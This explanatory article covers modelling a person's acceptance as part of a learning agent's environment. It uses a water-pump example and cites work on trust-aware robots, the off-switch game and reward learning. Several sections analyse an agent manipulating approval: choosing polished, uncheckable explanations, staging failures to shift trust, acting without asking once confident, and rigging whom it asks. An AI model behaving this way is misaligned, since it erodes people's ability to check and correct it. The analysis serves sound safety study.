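# Treating people as part of a learning agent's environment: what happens when human acceptance becomes an observation

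## What does it mean to put a person inside the agent's environment?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by acting and receiving signals in return. Everything outside the agent that responds to its actions is its environment. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent, and a cleaning robot's is the room. Many agents also deal with people who oversee them, take their advice or live with the results. A designer has to decide how to model those people, and one option is to treat them as part of the environment. The agent then receives a person's "yes" or "no" as it would a sensor reading, and it can learn what tends to produce a "yes".

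Several fields model people as part of an agent's environment, and no single paper founded the approach. A version appears in human-robot interaction by 2012, when *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) treated a human teacher's signals as a robot's observations. Engineers who design decision aids, researchers on assistance games (two-player models where only the person knows the shared goal), and builders of tests for language-model agents each have their own version. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021) raises the idea only as an aside, in a footnote saying that an agent could in theory treat all input, including human advice, as sensory input from the environment.

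### The loop, and a pump that shakes

In an invented example, a maintenance agent works for a water company where a pump has started to vibrate. The agent reads the sensors and proposes a repair plan with a short explanation, and the site manager accepts or refuses the plan. If she accepts, a crew carries it out. The next morning, the agent gets new readings and makes a new proposal.

Each pass through this loop has a situation, an action, a new situation and a number called the reward. Suppose the company's software gives the agent 10 points for every day the pump runs smoothly and deducts 3 for every repair. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run, so the agent may accept a 3-point deduction for a repair today in return for a month of smooth running.

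The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state is the expected discounted sum

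$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

"Markov" means that the current state already contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the state. The maintenance agent doesn't: it has a vibration reading, and the worn bearing (if there is one) sits inside a steel housing. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations $O$ and a rule $\Omega(o \mid s')$ for how likely each observation is in each state. The agent then keeps a belief $b$, a probability for every state it might be in, and revises it after each action and observation:

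$$b'(s') \propto \Omega(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum predicts which state the world is probably in now, and the factor in front reweights that prediction by how likely the agent's latest observation is in each state. A policy in a POMDP maps beliefs to actions, so the same vibration reading can lead to different actions after different histories.

Including people in an agent's environment makes it partially observable, even when the agent can see all the machinery. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) points out that settings with several agents are typically partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), because no agent has access to the others' observations, policies or rewards. For example, an agent can't directly measure a manager's trust.

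### Folding the manager into the environment

The construction first expands the state to a pair $(w, h)$. $w$ is the physical condition of the pump and the rest of the site, and $h$ is whatever about the manager affects her replies, including what she believes about the pump, how much she trusts the agent, and how much attention she has left. The agent's action also expands to include both a plan $p$ and an explanation $e$.

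The manager responds with $y$, accept or refuse. Her behaviour is a policy in the same sense as the agent's, $\pi_H(y \mid h, p, e, z(w))$, where $z(w)$ is the part of the world she can see for herself, such as the noise the pump makes. Then things happen. The pump changes in a way that depends on whether the crew went in, $P_W(w' \mid w, p, y)$. The manager changes as well, because she has read an explanation and will see how the repair turned out, $P_H(h' \mid h, p, e, y, w')$. Summing over her possible replies gives

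$$T(w', h' \mid w, h, p, e) = \sum_y \pi_H(y \mid h, p, e, z(w))\; P_W(w' \mid w, p, y)\; P_H(h' \mid h, p, e, y, w').$$

The left-hand side contains no $y$ and no second decision-maker. It is an ordinary transition function over pairs.

Suppose a pump vibrates because its bearing is worn, and an agent proposes a replacement to a manager, who can accept or reject the plan. Replacing the bearing cures the vibration 95% of the time, and without a repair the vibration stops by itself 5% of the time. A manager with high trust in the agent accepts the plan with probability 0.9, and one with low trust accepts it with probability 0.4. Proposing the replacement therefore leads to a quiet pump with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 with the trusting manager, and 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41 with the wary one. To the agent, this difference looks just like a tool that works better on some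 days than on others.

The agent also observes her reply, alongside the sensor readings. In a textbook POMDP, observations depend on the new state, so the modeller stores her reply $y$ in the state as "last reply" and lets the agent observe it. If the agent initially considers high and low trust equally likely, a refusal lowers the probability it assigns to high trust to about 14%, ignoring any change in the trust itself.

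This is close to how published systems work. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that clears a table while a person watches and may step in. The model's state combines the visible world with the person's hidden trust, and its transition dynamics include both the person's decision rule and how trust changes. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) is more explicit. Its assistant does not know the human's policy, so the environment's transition function captures the state changes that come from human actions. Nobody then has to write out the sum over $y$, because an agent that learns by trial and error encounters the resulting transitions directly.

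In Woodward and Wood's experiment, the teacher could signal only by pressing the spacebar, which meant approval. The robot's model included a hidden variable for why the teacher might press it: to approve the choice of ball, to approve its position, or by accident (a 0.5% chance at each half-second step). The language-model counterpart is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test. It pairs a database that responds deterministically to the agent's commands with a simulated user, played by GPT-4, whose responses are stochastic. Each message from the agent moves the user to a new state, and the agent receives the user's next message as an observation.

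This depends on two conditions. The first is that $h$ contains whatever in the manager's past affects her replies. Chen and colleagues start from a person whose decision could depend on the entire history of the interaction. Because that is computationally intractable, they replace the history with a single trust score, which they acknowledge is an approximation. If the manager also listens to what the night shift says about the agent, and $h$ leaves that out, the effect will look like noise.

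The other condition is that $\pi_H$ stays fixed. The manager can still learn, come to dislike the agent or get tired, as long as the model already includes the rule for how she changes. The problem is then an ordinary POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits Shah and colleagues with proving that, in assistance games, finding the best assistant for a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP.

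### Two other places to put her

A designer could instead treat the person as a teacher outside the environment. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) separates the environment, the agent, and a human who receives information and returns advice. It assumes that this human knows roughly how the advice will be used and tries in good faith to help. At the water company, this would be a retired engineer who reads last year's proposals and marks each one good or bad. Her marks shape the policy, but the pumps can operate without her approval.

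Chatbot training largely follows this pattern. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rate or compare answers, and a model trained to predict their judgements supplies the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the human in this setup as "an exogenous source of feedback", and warn that annotators can be fooled into praising unhelpful answers. So the agent can still influence a teacher who is left out of the environment, but leaving her out removes $h$, the variable that would have shown that influence.

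The other alternative is to treat the person as a second player. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a follow-up to Yao and colleagues' test, uses a decentralised POMDP, in which the agent and the user each have their own actions and work toward a shared reward. In its telecom tasks, the user operates the phone, and success means that the mobile data works again.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that in assistance games, the robot's belief after a human action depends on the human's entire policy, because the policy determines how likely that action was in each case. A manager's refusal of a first proposal is strong evidence against the plan if she refuses only when she has spotted a mistake, but it is no evidence if she always refuses the first proposal to see whether a better one follows. An agent can learn either habit if it stays fixed. But if the manager chooses her habit in response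 to the agent's policy, and chooses again when that policy changes, the agent has no single transition function to learn. $h$ can capture experience that changes her but not this kind of strategy, so treating her as part of the environment is then an approximation that may or may not be a good one.

### Prediction and steering

Treating the person as part of the environment lets designers use decades of work on MDPs and POMDPs, and it lets the agent plan around how people will react. Chen and colleagues tested this on the table-clearing task with 201 participants in simulation and 20 with a real robot. A robot that did not model trust reached first for the wine glass, the object with the highest reward, and wary participants stopped it. The robot that modelled trust moved the plastic bottles first and reached for the glass once its estimate of trust had risen. Participants intervened significantly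 less often with this robot.

An available algorithm may not be effective, though. Laidlaw and colleagues tried PPO, a popular general-purpose learning algorithm, on an assistant that helps a simulated person build houses in Minecraft without knowing the design. The person needed about 200 building actions alone and 203 with the PPO assistant. The assistant had learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. With the researchers' own method, which predicts the person's actions separately and then plans, the person needed 158.

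An agent can use a model that predicts a person's reactions to steer them. In the transition function above, the explanation $e$ affects the pump only through the manager. If some explanation raises the wary manager's acceptance from 0.4 to 0.7, the probability of a quiet pump rises from 0.41 to 0.68. A planner will choose that explanation because it raises this probability, and the calculation has no term for whether the explanation is accurate.

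When Chen and colleagues' robot was likely to drop the glass (a penalty of 9 points, against none for a dropped bottle), the computed strategy for an over-trusting partner was to fail with the bottles on purpose. The partner's trust fell, and the partner stepped in when the robot reached for the glass. This strategy came from maximising the team's reward, without anyone programming it. It arguably served the person by preventing a broken glass, but it was also a staged failure meant to change their mind. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) make the general point that an agent with a model of what people expect can conform to those expectations or change them by explaining, and can also use the model to obfuscate and deceive.

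### True explanations and faithful ones

An accurate explanation has to meet two requirements that are easy to confuse. It must make true claims about the world, and it must be faithful, meaning that it gives the reasons that actually produced the agent's choice.

Suppose the agent proposes a new bearing and explains that the pump is vibrating at a frequency typical of a worn one. The crew opens the pump and finds the bearing worn, so the explanation was true. But it was unfaithful if the policy chose the plan because pumps in that building got new bearings every spring in its training data, and would have chosen the same plan for a silent pump. The manager would then wrongly expect the agent to react when the vibration changes. An explanation can also be faithful but false. The agent may have chosen the plan because of the vibration, as it said, when the sensor's mount had come loose and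 the pump was fine.

We can test the first property by opening the pump, and the second by changing the reading and seeing whether the plan changes. Many explanation tools never run the second test. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021), a survey, reports that the most common approach to contrastive explanations ("why this action and not that one?") is to train a separate observer to model the agent's behaviour. It also reports that general-purpose tools of this kind can predict the behaviour without explaining the internal reasoning behind it. Such an observer would predict the bearing agent's behaviour very well for as long as spring and vibration happened to coincide.

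In this construction, the explanation $e$ is just a component of the action. The definition of a POMDP doesn't require it to reflect $w$ or the process that selected $p$. If training produces accurate explanations, it is because the reward or the manager's policy makes inaccurate ones lead to lower reward.

### Acceptance is not understanding

The agent observes acceptance, such as a signature, a click or a crew being sent out. Acceptance is different from understanding the explanation. A fair test of the manager's understanding would be whether she can say what the agent would propose if the vibration vanished, or recognise a case where the plan is wrong. Acceptance is also different from satisfaction with the explanation, since she may find it excellent and still refuse the plan because the budget has run out.

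*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) provides data on how far acceptance can differ from good judgement. Online participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen while a robot advised light or heavy armour. The robot was right 70% of the time, but participants did not know this. The researchers used data from 196 people to fit a POMDP with trust and mental workload as hidden states, and agreement and response time as observations. In the high-trust state, people agreed with the robot with probability 97.87%.

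That figure is a parameter of a model in which agreement depends on trust alone, so it can't represent someone who weighs each recommendation separately. Some of the agreement was also sensible, because wearing heavy armour unnecessarily added four seconds, while meeting a gunman in light armour added twenty. A participant could rationally follow advice to wear heavy armour even if she thought the advice was probably mistaken, because the penalty for being wrong was small.

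The robot's most detailed display, which included seven thermal images from inside the building, was the most likely to move people from high trust to low in three of the four combinations of advice and past experience. Akash and colleagues suggest that participants could now catch faulty recommendations themselves. If so, people accepted less of the advice when they were better able to judge it. An agent rewarded for agreement would have hidden the images, but the researchers' own controller aimed for correct and quick decisions.

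An explanation can be true and faithful and still not satisfy the person who asked for it. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical household robot that takes an unwashed shirt out of the washing machine. Asked why, it replies that the shirt was in the washing machine. That was the basis of its decision, but it is useless to the owner, who wanted to hear that soaking the shirt first makes the dirt easier to remove. The paper also draws on a distinction from cognitive science between an explanation's likeliness, or how probable it is, and its loveliness, which covers qualities such as simplicity. People tend to prefer explanations with fewer causes. If the pump has a worn bearing and also a misaligned shaft that will ruin the next bearing by autumn, the manager may well prefer the explanation that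 mentions only the bearing.

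## Is a person's acceptance evidence for the agent, or the thing it is trying to get?

When the site manager accepts a repair plan, the agent can use her "yes" as evidence about something it can't see, such as the state of the bearing. It can also count the "yes" as a success in itself. The signal is the same in both cases, but the designer puts it in the observation rule $\Omega$ to treat it as evidence and in the reward $R$ to treat it as a goal. That choice largely determines which explanations the agent has reason to give.

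### A spacebar press as evidence

Woodward and Wood designed their robot to treat approval only as evidence. Its virtual world contained three balls. The human teacher had a card showing which ball to move, which other ball to place it relative to, and which of four distances to leave between them, which made 24 possible tasks. The robot could light up a ball, pick it up or slide it, and it had to work out the task from the teacher's spacebar presses alone.

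A single press carries little information, so the robot's model relied on timing. Once the robot lit the ball that the teacher wanted moved, the modelled chance of a press in each half-second step rose from zero to 10% over two seconds. When the light went off, the chance fell away over another two seconds. A press reset it, because people usually wait a little before pressing again. Woodward and Wood chose these numbers by intuition. The model also made a small allowance for accidental presses. It assigned a probability to every press and every silence under each of the 24 tasks, so the robot could update its belief about the task by Bayes' rule.

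Nothing in the robot's objective rewarded presses. Its cost at each step was the entropy of its belief about the task,

$$C(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of task $x$. Entropy is highest when all the tasks look equally likely and zero when one is certain. The robot looked 2.5 seconds ahead, picked the action that promised the lowest entropy, and announced its answer once one task passed 98%.

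The POMDP robot identified the task correctly with all 22 teachers. Each teacher also taught a robot controlled by a hidden person. The hidden person was faster and got slightly higher ratings for intelligence (9.30 against 8.26 out of 10, not a significant difference). The person often announced the answer after one press at the final position, while the POMDP robot always tried other distances first, presumably in case the press had been a mistake.

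This caution helped when teachers made mistakes. In one trial, the teacher accidentally pressed the spacebar at the three-second mark, while the robot was lighting a ball that had no part in the task. The robot's belief that the ball was relevant rose sharply, and it picked the ball up and tried it in various positions. As no further presses came, the probability that the first press had been an accident gradually rose, and after 36 seconds the robot put the ball down and looked elsewhere.

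If each press had earned the robot a point instead, the accidental press would have been worth as much as any other, and the robot would have had no incentive to work out why it happened. The robot would also have had an incentive never to announce its answer, because doing so ended the trial and stopped the presses.

In *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, Woodward and Wood (2012) propose treating every signal from a teacher as an observation, including words, gestures and even rewards. They leave open whether any such signal should ever count toward the agent's utility. They do consider approval appropriate as a reward for transferring low-level skills, such as working a simulated car's throttle to get it out of a ravine.

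An agent of this sort still has reasons to influence people. Woodward and Wood expect that a social robot might raise its eyebrows to show uncertainty, because the teacher would then give more instruction. But the robot is seeking information, and a favourable answer has no value to it in itself.

### Labels that reveal the user

A person's responses can also show an agent what that person believes. In *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021), a simulated rescue robot explains its actions to a supervisor, who labels each step as expected or unexpected. There are five types of supervisor, each with different misconceptions. One type thinks refuelling is a waste of effort and that driving through a puddle could break the robot.

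The robot does not know which type it is dealing with, so the type is the hidden part of the POMDP's state. If $b_k(t)$ is the probability of type $t$ at step $k$, the labels change it to

$$b_{k+1}(t) \propto b_k(t) \prod_{i=1}^{k+1} P(l_i \mid \tau_i, E, t),$$

where $l_i$ is the label for the robot's step $\tau_i$ and $E$ is the set of explanations the supervisor has already received. A supervisor who finds the refuelling odd is probably of the type that considers it pointless. The robot can even hold back an explanation to see whether the supervisor is puzzled without it.

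Soni and colleagues tested the system with 40 people, assigning them the five sets of beliefs. Half got explanations that the robot adapted to their labels, and the other half got explanations meant to satisfy every type at once. The adapted explanations led to shorter sessions (101 seconds against 120), fewer steps that people still found unexpected at the end (0.65 against 1.45), and better scores on a four-point quiz about the robot's task (3.45 against 2.6). The quiz matters because it tested understanding separately from the labels.

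In this system, however, the labels were both evidence and reward. Each "unexpected" label counted as a cost, so the robot had an incentive to obtain "expected" labels for their own sake. It could not obtain them by lying, because the only messages it could send were facts about its own model of the task, such as the reward for picking up the first-aid kit. But the cost function did not reward true messages over false ones. If the designers had added a false message that made more steps look expected, the robot would have scored better by using it.

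### One repair, two explanations

Suppose the maintenance agent can give either a checkable or a polished explanation for the same plan. With a checkable explanation, the agent tells the manager which reading to look at and what she should find there. A polished explanation is fluent and confident but gives her little to test. The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from a published study. The agent thinks the plan has a 0.6 probability of being good. Carrying out a good plan scores 1 point, carrying out a bad one loses 2, and a refused plan scores 0.

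| | Checkable | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Manager accepts a good plan | 80% | 95% |
| Manager accepts a bad plan | 20% | 90% |
| Manager accepts, overall | 56% | 93% |
| Probability that the plan is good, after acceptance | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Probability that the plan is good, after refusal | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Expected value | 0.32 | −0.15 |

The third row comes from weighting the first two by 0.6 and 0.4. For the fourth, Bayes' rule divides the probability of a good plan that the manager accepts by the probability that she accepts at all:

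$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{accept}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.80}{0.56} \approx 0.86 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.93} \approx 0.61.$$

With the checkable explanation, a person is four times as likely to accept a good plan as a bad one, so a "yes" makes the agent much more confident that the plan is good. With the polished explanation, the person is only about 1.06 times as likely to accept a good plan, so a "yes" barely changes the agent's belief.

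An agent that maximises acceptance chooses the polished explanation, because its acceptance rate is 93% rather than 56%. The agent's confidence in the plan doesn't affect this choice, because people accept both good and bad plans more often when the explanation is polished. Some systems, including COMPASS, do reward acceptance.

An agent that earns 1 point for each good plan accepted and −2 for each bad one chooses the checkable explanation, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.80 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.20 × 2 = 0.32 per proposal. In every hundred proposals, the polished explanation leads people to accept nine more good plans but also 28 more bad ones, which lowers the expected value to −0.15.

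An agent that acts only to reduce its uncertainty, like the spacebar robot, would also choose the checkable explanation, however confident it was, unless it was already certain. Statistically, the polished explanation produces the same answers as taking the manager's judgements of the checkable explanation and randomly changing 88% of her refusals to acceptances and 3% of her acceptances to refusals. Those random changes can't add information about the pump.

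So acceptance from the same manager, with the same knowledge, can be useful evidence or nearly useless, depending on what the agent tells her.

### When the agent no longer needs her answer

Rewarding outcomes doesn't guarantee checkable explanations, though. If the agent's probability that the plan is good is $p$, the two explanations are worth

$$0.80p - 0.40(1-p) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95p - 1.80(1-p).$$

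The polished explanation has the higher expected value once $p$ passes about 0.90, because the manager's mistaken refusals of good plans then lose more value than her correct refusals of bad ones save. An agent that is 95% confident expects 0.74 from the checkable explanation and 0.81 from the polished one, so it switches to the polished one.

If the agent really is right 95% of the time, the company gains from this. But if it is overconfident and only 60% of these plans are good, it will still choose the polished explanation, and the company will lose an average of 0.15 points per proposal when it could have gained 0.32. The agent will have removed most of the manager's chance to catch its mistakes in the situation where she would have been most useful.

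*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a closely related choice. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person, $U$. It can act at once, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person lets the robot go ahead when $U$ is positive and switches it off when $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. It is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, even if the robot is very confident in its action.

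Real people make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. The robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term measures what the robot gains from the person's knowledge. The second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. As the robot becomes more certain, $\sigma^2$ shrinks and the first term disappears, but the second remains. A confident robot therefore stops waiting for a fallible person's decision. Sometimes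 we would want this. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

The maintenance agent faces the same trade-off if it can send the crew without asking. At 60% confidence, acting alone is worth −0.2, against 0.32 for asking with a checkable explanation. At 95%, acting alone is worth more, 0.85 against 0.74. Asking with a polished explanation is a middle option, because the manager can still refuse but refuses only one bad plan in ten.

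Later work extends the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn a person's tastes from the person's choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. Many taste curves fit a handful of choices, so the robot remains uncertain. They find that the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it has this uncertainty.

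An agent that is uncertain about a person's preferences might still not defer to that person. Neth (2025) gives two reasons in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The agent might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn the person's actual preferences.

Designers can't fix this by making the agent as doubtful as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. A robot that is too certain is hard to correct, and one that is too uncertain isn't much use.

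Their paper also warns against treating a person as "an ordinary part of the environment", by which they mean replacing her decision with a random event that has a fixed probability, whatever the value of $U$. A robot with that model never gains by waiting, because it learns nothing from her answer. The construction that folds the water company's manager into the environment avoids this problem, because her reply depends on $z(w)$, the part of the world that she can see. In this respect, a modeller can safely put her in the environment if the model keeps the link between her answer and the facts. The polished explanation nearly breaks that link in reality. She accepts 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, so her answer is close to a random event with a fixed probability.

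### What the person is in a position to know

Spacebar presses were good evidence partly because they concerned something the teacher knew. She had the card and knew which ball she wanted moved, so she could press the key by accident but could hardly be wrong about the task. The manager is likewise an authority on her budget and priorities, but she has only limited information about the bearing.

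In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study cases where a person and an AI assistant each see only part of the situation. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system earns 3 points on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for 1.0 fails harmlessly on 2.0 and loses 1 point, while code for 2.0 crashes a computer running 1.0 and loses 5.

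If the assistant always asks first, the user can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is to say yes only if she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So an assistant can have good reason to act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

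Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to ask if it knows everything the person knows, and that it can always defer to her if she knows everything it knows. But they also show that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less.

A rational person's approval can also give an agent no information about a danger. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the bracket is giving way, which the operator on the floor can't see. To her, a safe retrieval is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, and she puts the chance of a hazard at 0.3. Her expected value from approving is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve.

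The robot would learn something from the operator's "yes" about how she weighs speed against safety, but nothing about the bracket. In Tong's model, the robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking carries a 100-point penalty. It expects her to approve anyway, so it goes ahead with the retrieval it knows is hazardous. A robot that could withdraw the proposal would avoid this. The problem also disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when something is wrong, because the operator can then treat the request as a warning and stop the retrieval.

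### When the answer decides the goal

In some designs, a person's answer determines what the agent will try to achieve from then on. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse agents that learn their reward function while maximising it. They argue that human feedback then becomes something for the agent to optimise, even if the designer meant it only as information.

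Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and who will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. Reward is easier to get from banking, which gives 10, than from medicine, which gives 1. The child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so a reward-maximising child asks the mother. The child appears to be learning what to want, but has picked the goal by picking whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this "riggable". A maintenance agent could do the same if it could choose whether to send each plan to the day manager or the night manager, and if the software treated the manager's answer as settling whether the plan was good.

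If the child instead knows only that both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact that the child couldn't have chosen. Armstrong and colleagues call a process "uninfluenceable" if the right reward function depends only on the environment and the agent's observations merely provide evidence about it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has a similar category, "direct learning" agents, which use what people tell them as information about a fixed intended reward.

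An agent that can't shift the expected answer may still gain by manipulating how the answer is determined. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win. But the agent has reason to swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

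### Mistaking produced acceptance for confirmation

An agent that treats acceptance purely as evidence can still misread it if it ignores how it influenced the answer. Suppose the maintenance agent learned from last year's records that managers accept 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Engineers wrote the explanations that year, and managers could check them. Now the agent gives a manager a polished explanation, and she accepts the plan. Using the old rates, the agent raises its confidence in the plan from 0.6 to 0.86. The correct figure is 0.61, because the polished explanation would have led her to accept a bad plan almost as readily as a good one.

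The error grows if a second manager, judging independently, accepts the same explanation. The agent's confidence then rises to 0.96, when it should be 0.63. This is well above 0.90, the level at which an agent rewarded for outcomes begins to prefer polished explanations. The agent now seems to have a good reason to keep using them, and every further acceptance will seem to confirm that it was right.

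The correct calculation uses the acceptance rates for the explanation $e$ that the agent actually gave:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{accept}, e) \propto P(\text{accept} \mid \text{good}, e)\, P(\text{good}).$$

Bayes' rule still applies here, and the formula is simple, but the rates in it are hard to find. Finding them may take a model of what the manager believed when she answered.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related error, in which a system treats its own action as evidence. A prize is hidden in one of two boxes. An expert who knows its location always opens the right box, so a model trained on records of the expert's choices correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize. The model then has to choose a box itself without knowing where the prize is, and it picks one at random. If it treats its own pick like the expert's, it becomes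 certain that it has found the prize, when the real chance is one half.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, written $do(a)$. If $\theta$ is the location of the prize, then

$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta),$$

so choosing a box leaves the system's belief about the prize unchanged. It can learn from what it finds when it opens the box.

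If last year's engineers wrote confidently only about plans they had tested, the maintenance agent would delude itself in this way by treating its own confident explanation as evidence that someone had tested the plan. It can legitimately learn from the manager's acceptance, however, because that is an effect of the explanation. When it works out how surprising her "yes" was, it must take into account which explanation it gave.

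More training can correct such errors if it includes the right data. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a two-stage approach in which the model first learns the general structure of a task from data that leave out the hidden state, then trains online on the correct distribution. The second stage removes the delusion with little additional training. For the maintenance agent, that stage would have to include what the crews found when they opened the pumps. From acceptances alone, the agent could learn that managers accept 93% of its polished explanations, but not that they accept 90% of the bad plans, because those data don't show which plans were bad.

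## What changes when people refuse advice, adapt to the agent, or are changed by it?

An acceptance rate such as the 93% for polished explanations describes a person who reacts the same way every time. A real manager may turn a plan down and do what she did last year. She may stop trusting polished explanations after noticing that they often accompany bad plans. After a year with the agent, she may want different things from her pumps. A designer can handle refusal with a small change to an ordinary MDP. If the manager adapts, the designer needs a model with two decision-makers, and if what she wants changes, it is unclear what the agent should maximise.

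### Advice for people who don't always take it

People often refuse advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. But their overrides raised profits on products in a growth stage, where the tool probably had little history to work from, and lowered them on products in decline.

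Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave aside why people refuse and model only the effect. The person has a habit, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which is what she did before the agent arrived. The agent recommends $\pi_{\text{alg}}$. She follows the recommendation with probability $\theta$, her adherence, and otherwise falls back on her habit. The policy that she actually carries out is

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\, \pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\, \pi_{\text{base}}.$$

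In an adherence-aware MDP, the goal is to find the recommended policy $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ that makes the resulting policy $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ perform best. Most algorithms that give advice instead recommend the decisions that would be best if people always followed them ($\theta = 1$).

In an invented example, an agent can recommend either of two options to a manager. The first is a two-step plan, flushing the pump this week and realigning its shaft next week, which is worth 10 points if she follows both steps and nothing otherwise. The second is a single repair, worth 7 points if she accepts it and nothing if she refuses. If she follows each recommendation independently with probability $\theta$, the two-step plan is worth $10\theta^2$ on average and the single repair $7\theta$, so the single repair is the better advice whenever $\theta$ is below 0.7. At $\theta = 0.6$, the single repair is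 worth 4.2 points and the two-step plan 3.6, even though a manager who always followed advice would do better with the two-step plan.

This depends on her deciding afresh each time. Suppose instead that 0.6 is an average over a company where six managers in ten always follow the agent and four never do. The chance that both steps happen is then 0.6 rather than 0.36, and the two-step plan wins by 6 points to 4.2. You can't tell these two cases apart from the average adherence alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that their model is exact when a person's decisions to follow advice are independent from one period to the next. The model also gives the best advice for someone who refuses at the worst possible moments, as long as her adherence never drops below $\theta$. They leave open whether it is exact for random refusals that persist over time.

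Following only some of the advice can also leave a person worse off than ignoring all of it, because falling back on habit partway through may be harmful. In the paper's main example, the person's usual route leads to a state that earns 1 point in every period. The agent recommends a detour that gives an extra 0.1 points on the way to the same state. But a person who falls back on habit during the detour ends up in a state that loses 1 point in every period. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compare the detour to a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. With a discount factor of 0.5, the habit alone is worth 0.50 and full adherence is worth 0.55, but following half of the advice is worth only 0.275. As the discount factor approaches 1, the loss grows without limit for any adherence level $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1.

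Half adherence can also be worth more than the habit or the advice alone. Its value is 0.775 in a variant where the habit is better than the advice once the person is on the detour.

To find the best advice, the designer replaces the consequences of each action with the consequences of recommending it:

$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = \theta\, P(s' \mid s, a) + (1-\theta) \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{base}}(a' \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a').$$

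The designer mixes the rewards in the same way. This gives an ordinary MDP, so it is another case of treating the person as part of the environment. The MDP's solution never does worse than the habit, because the agent can always recommend the habit.

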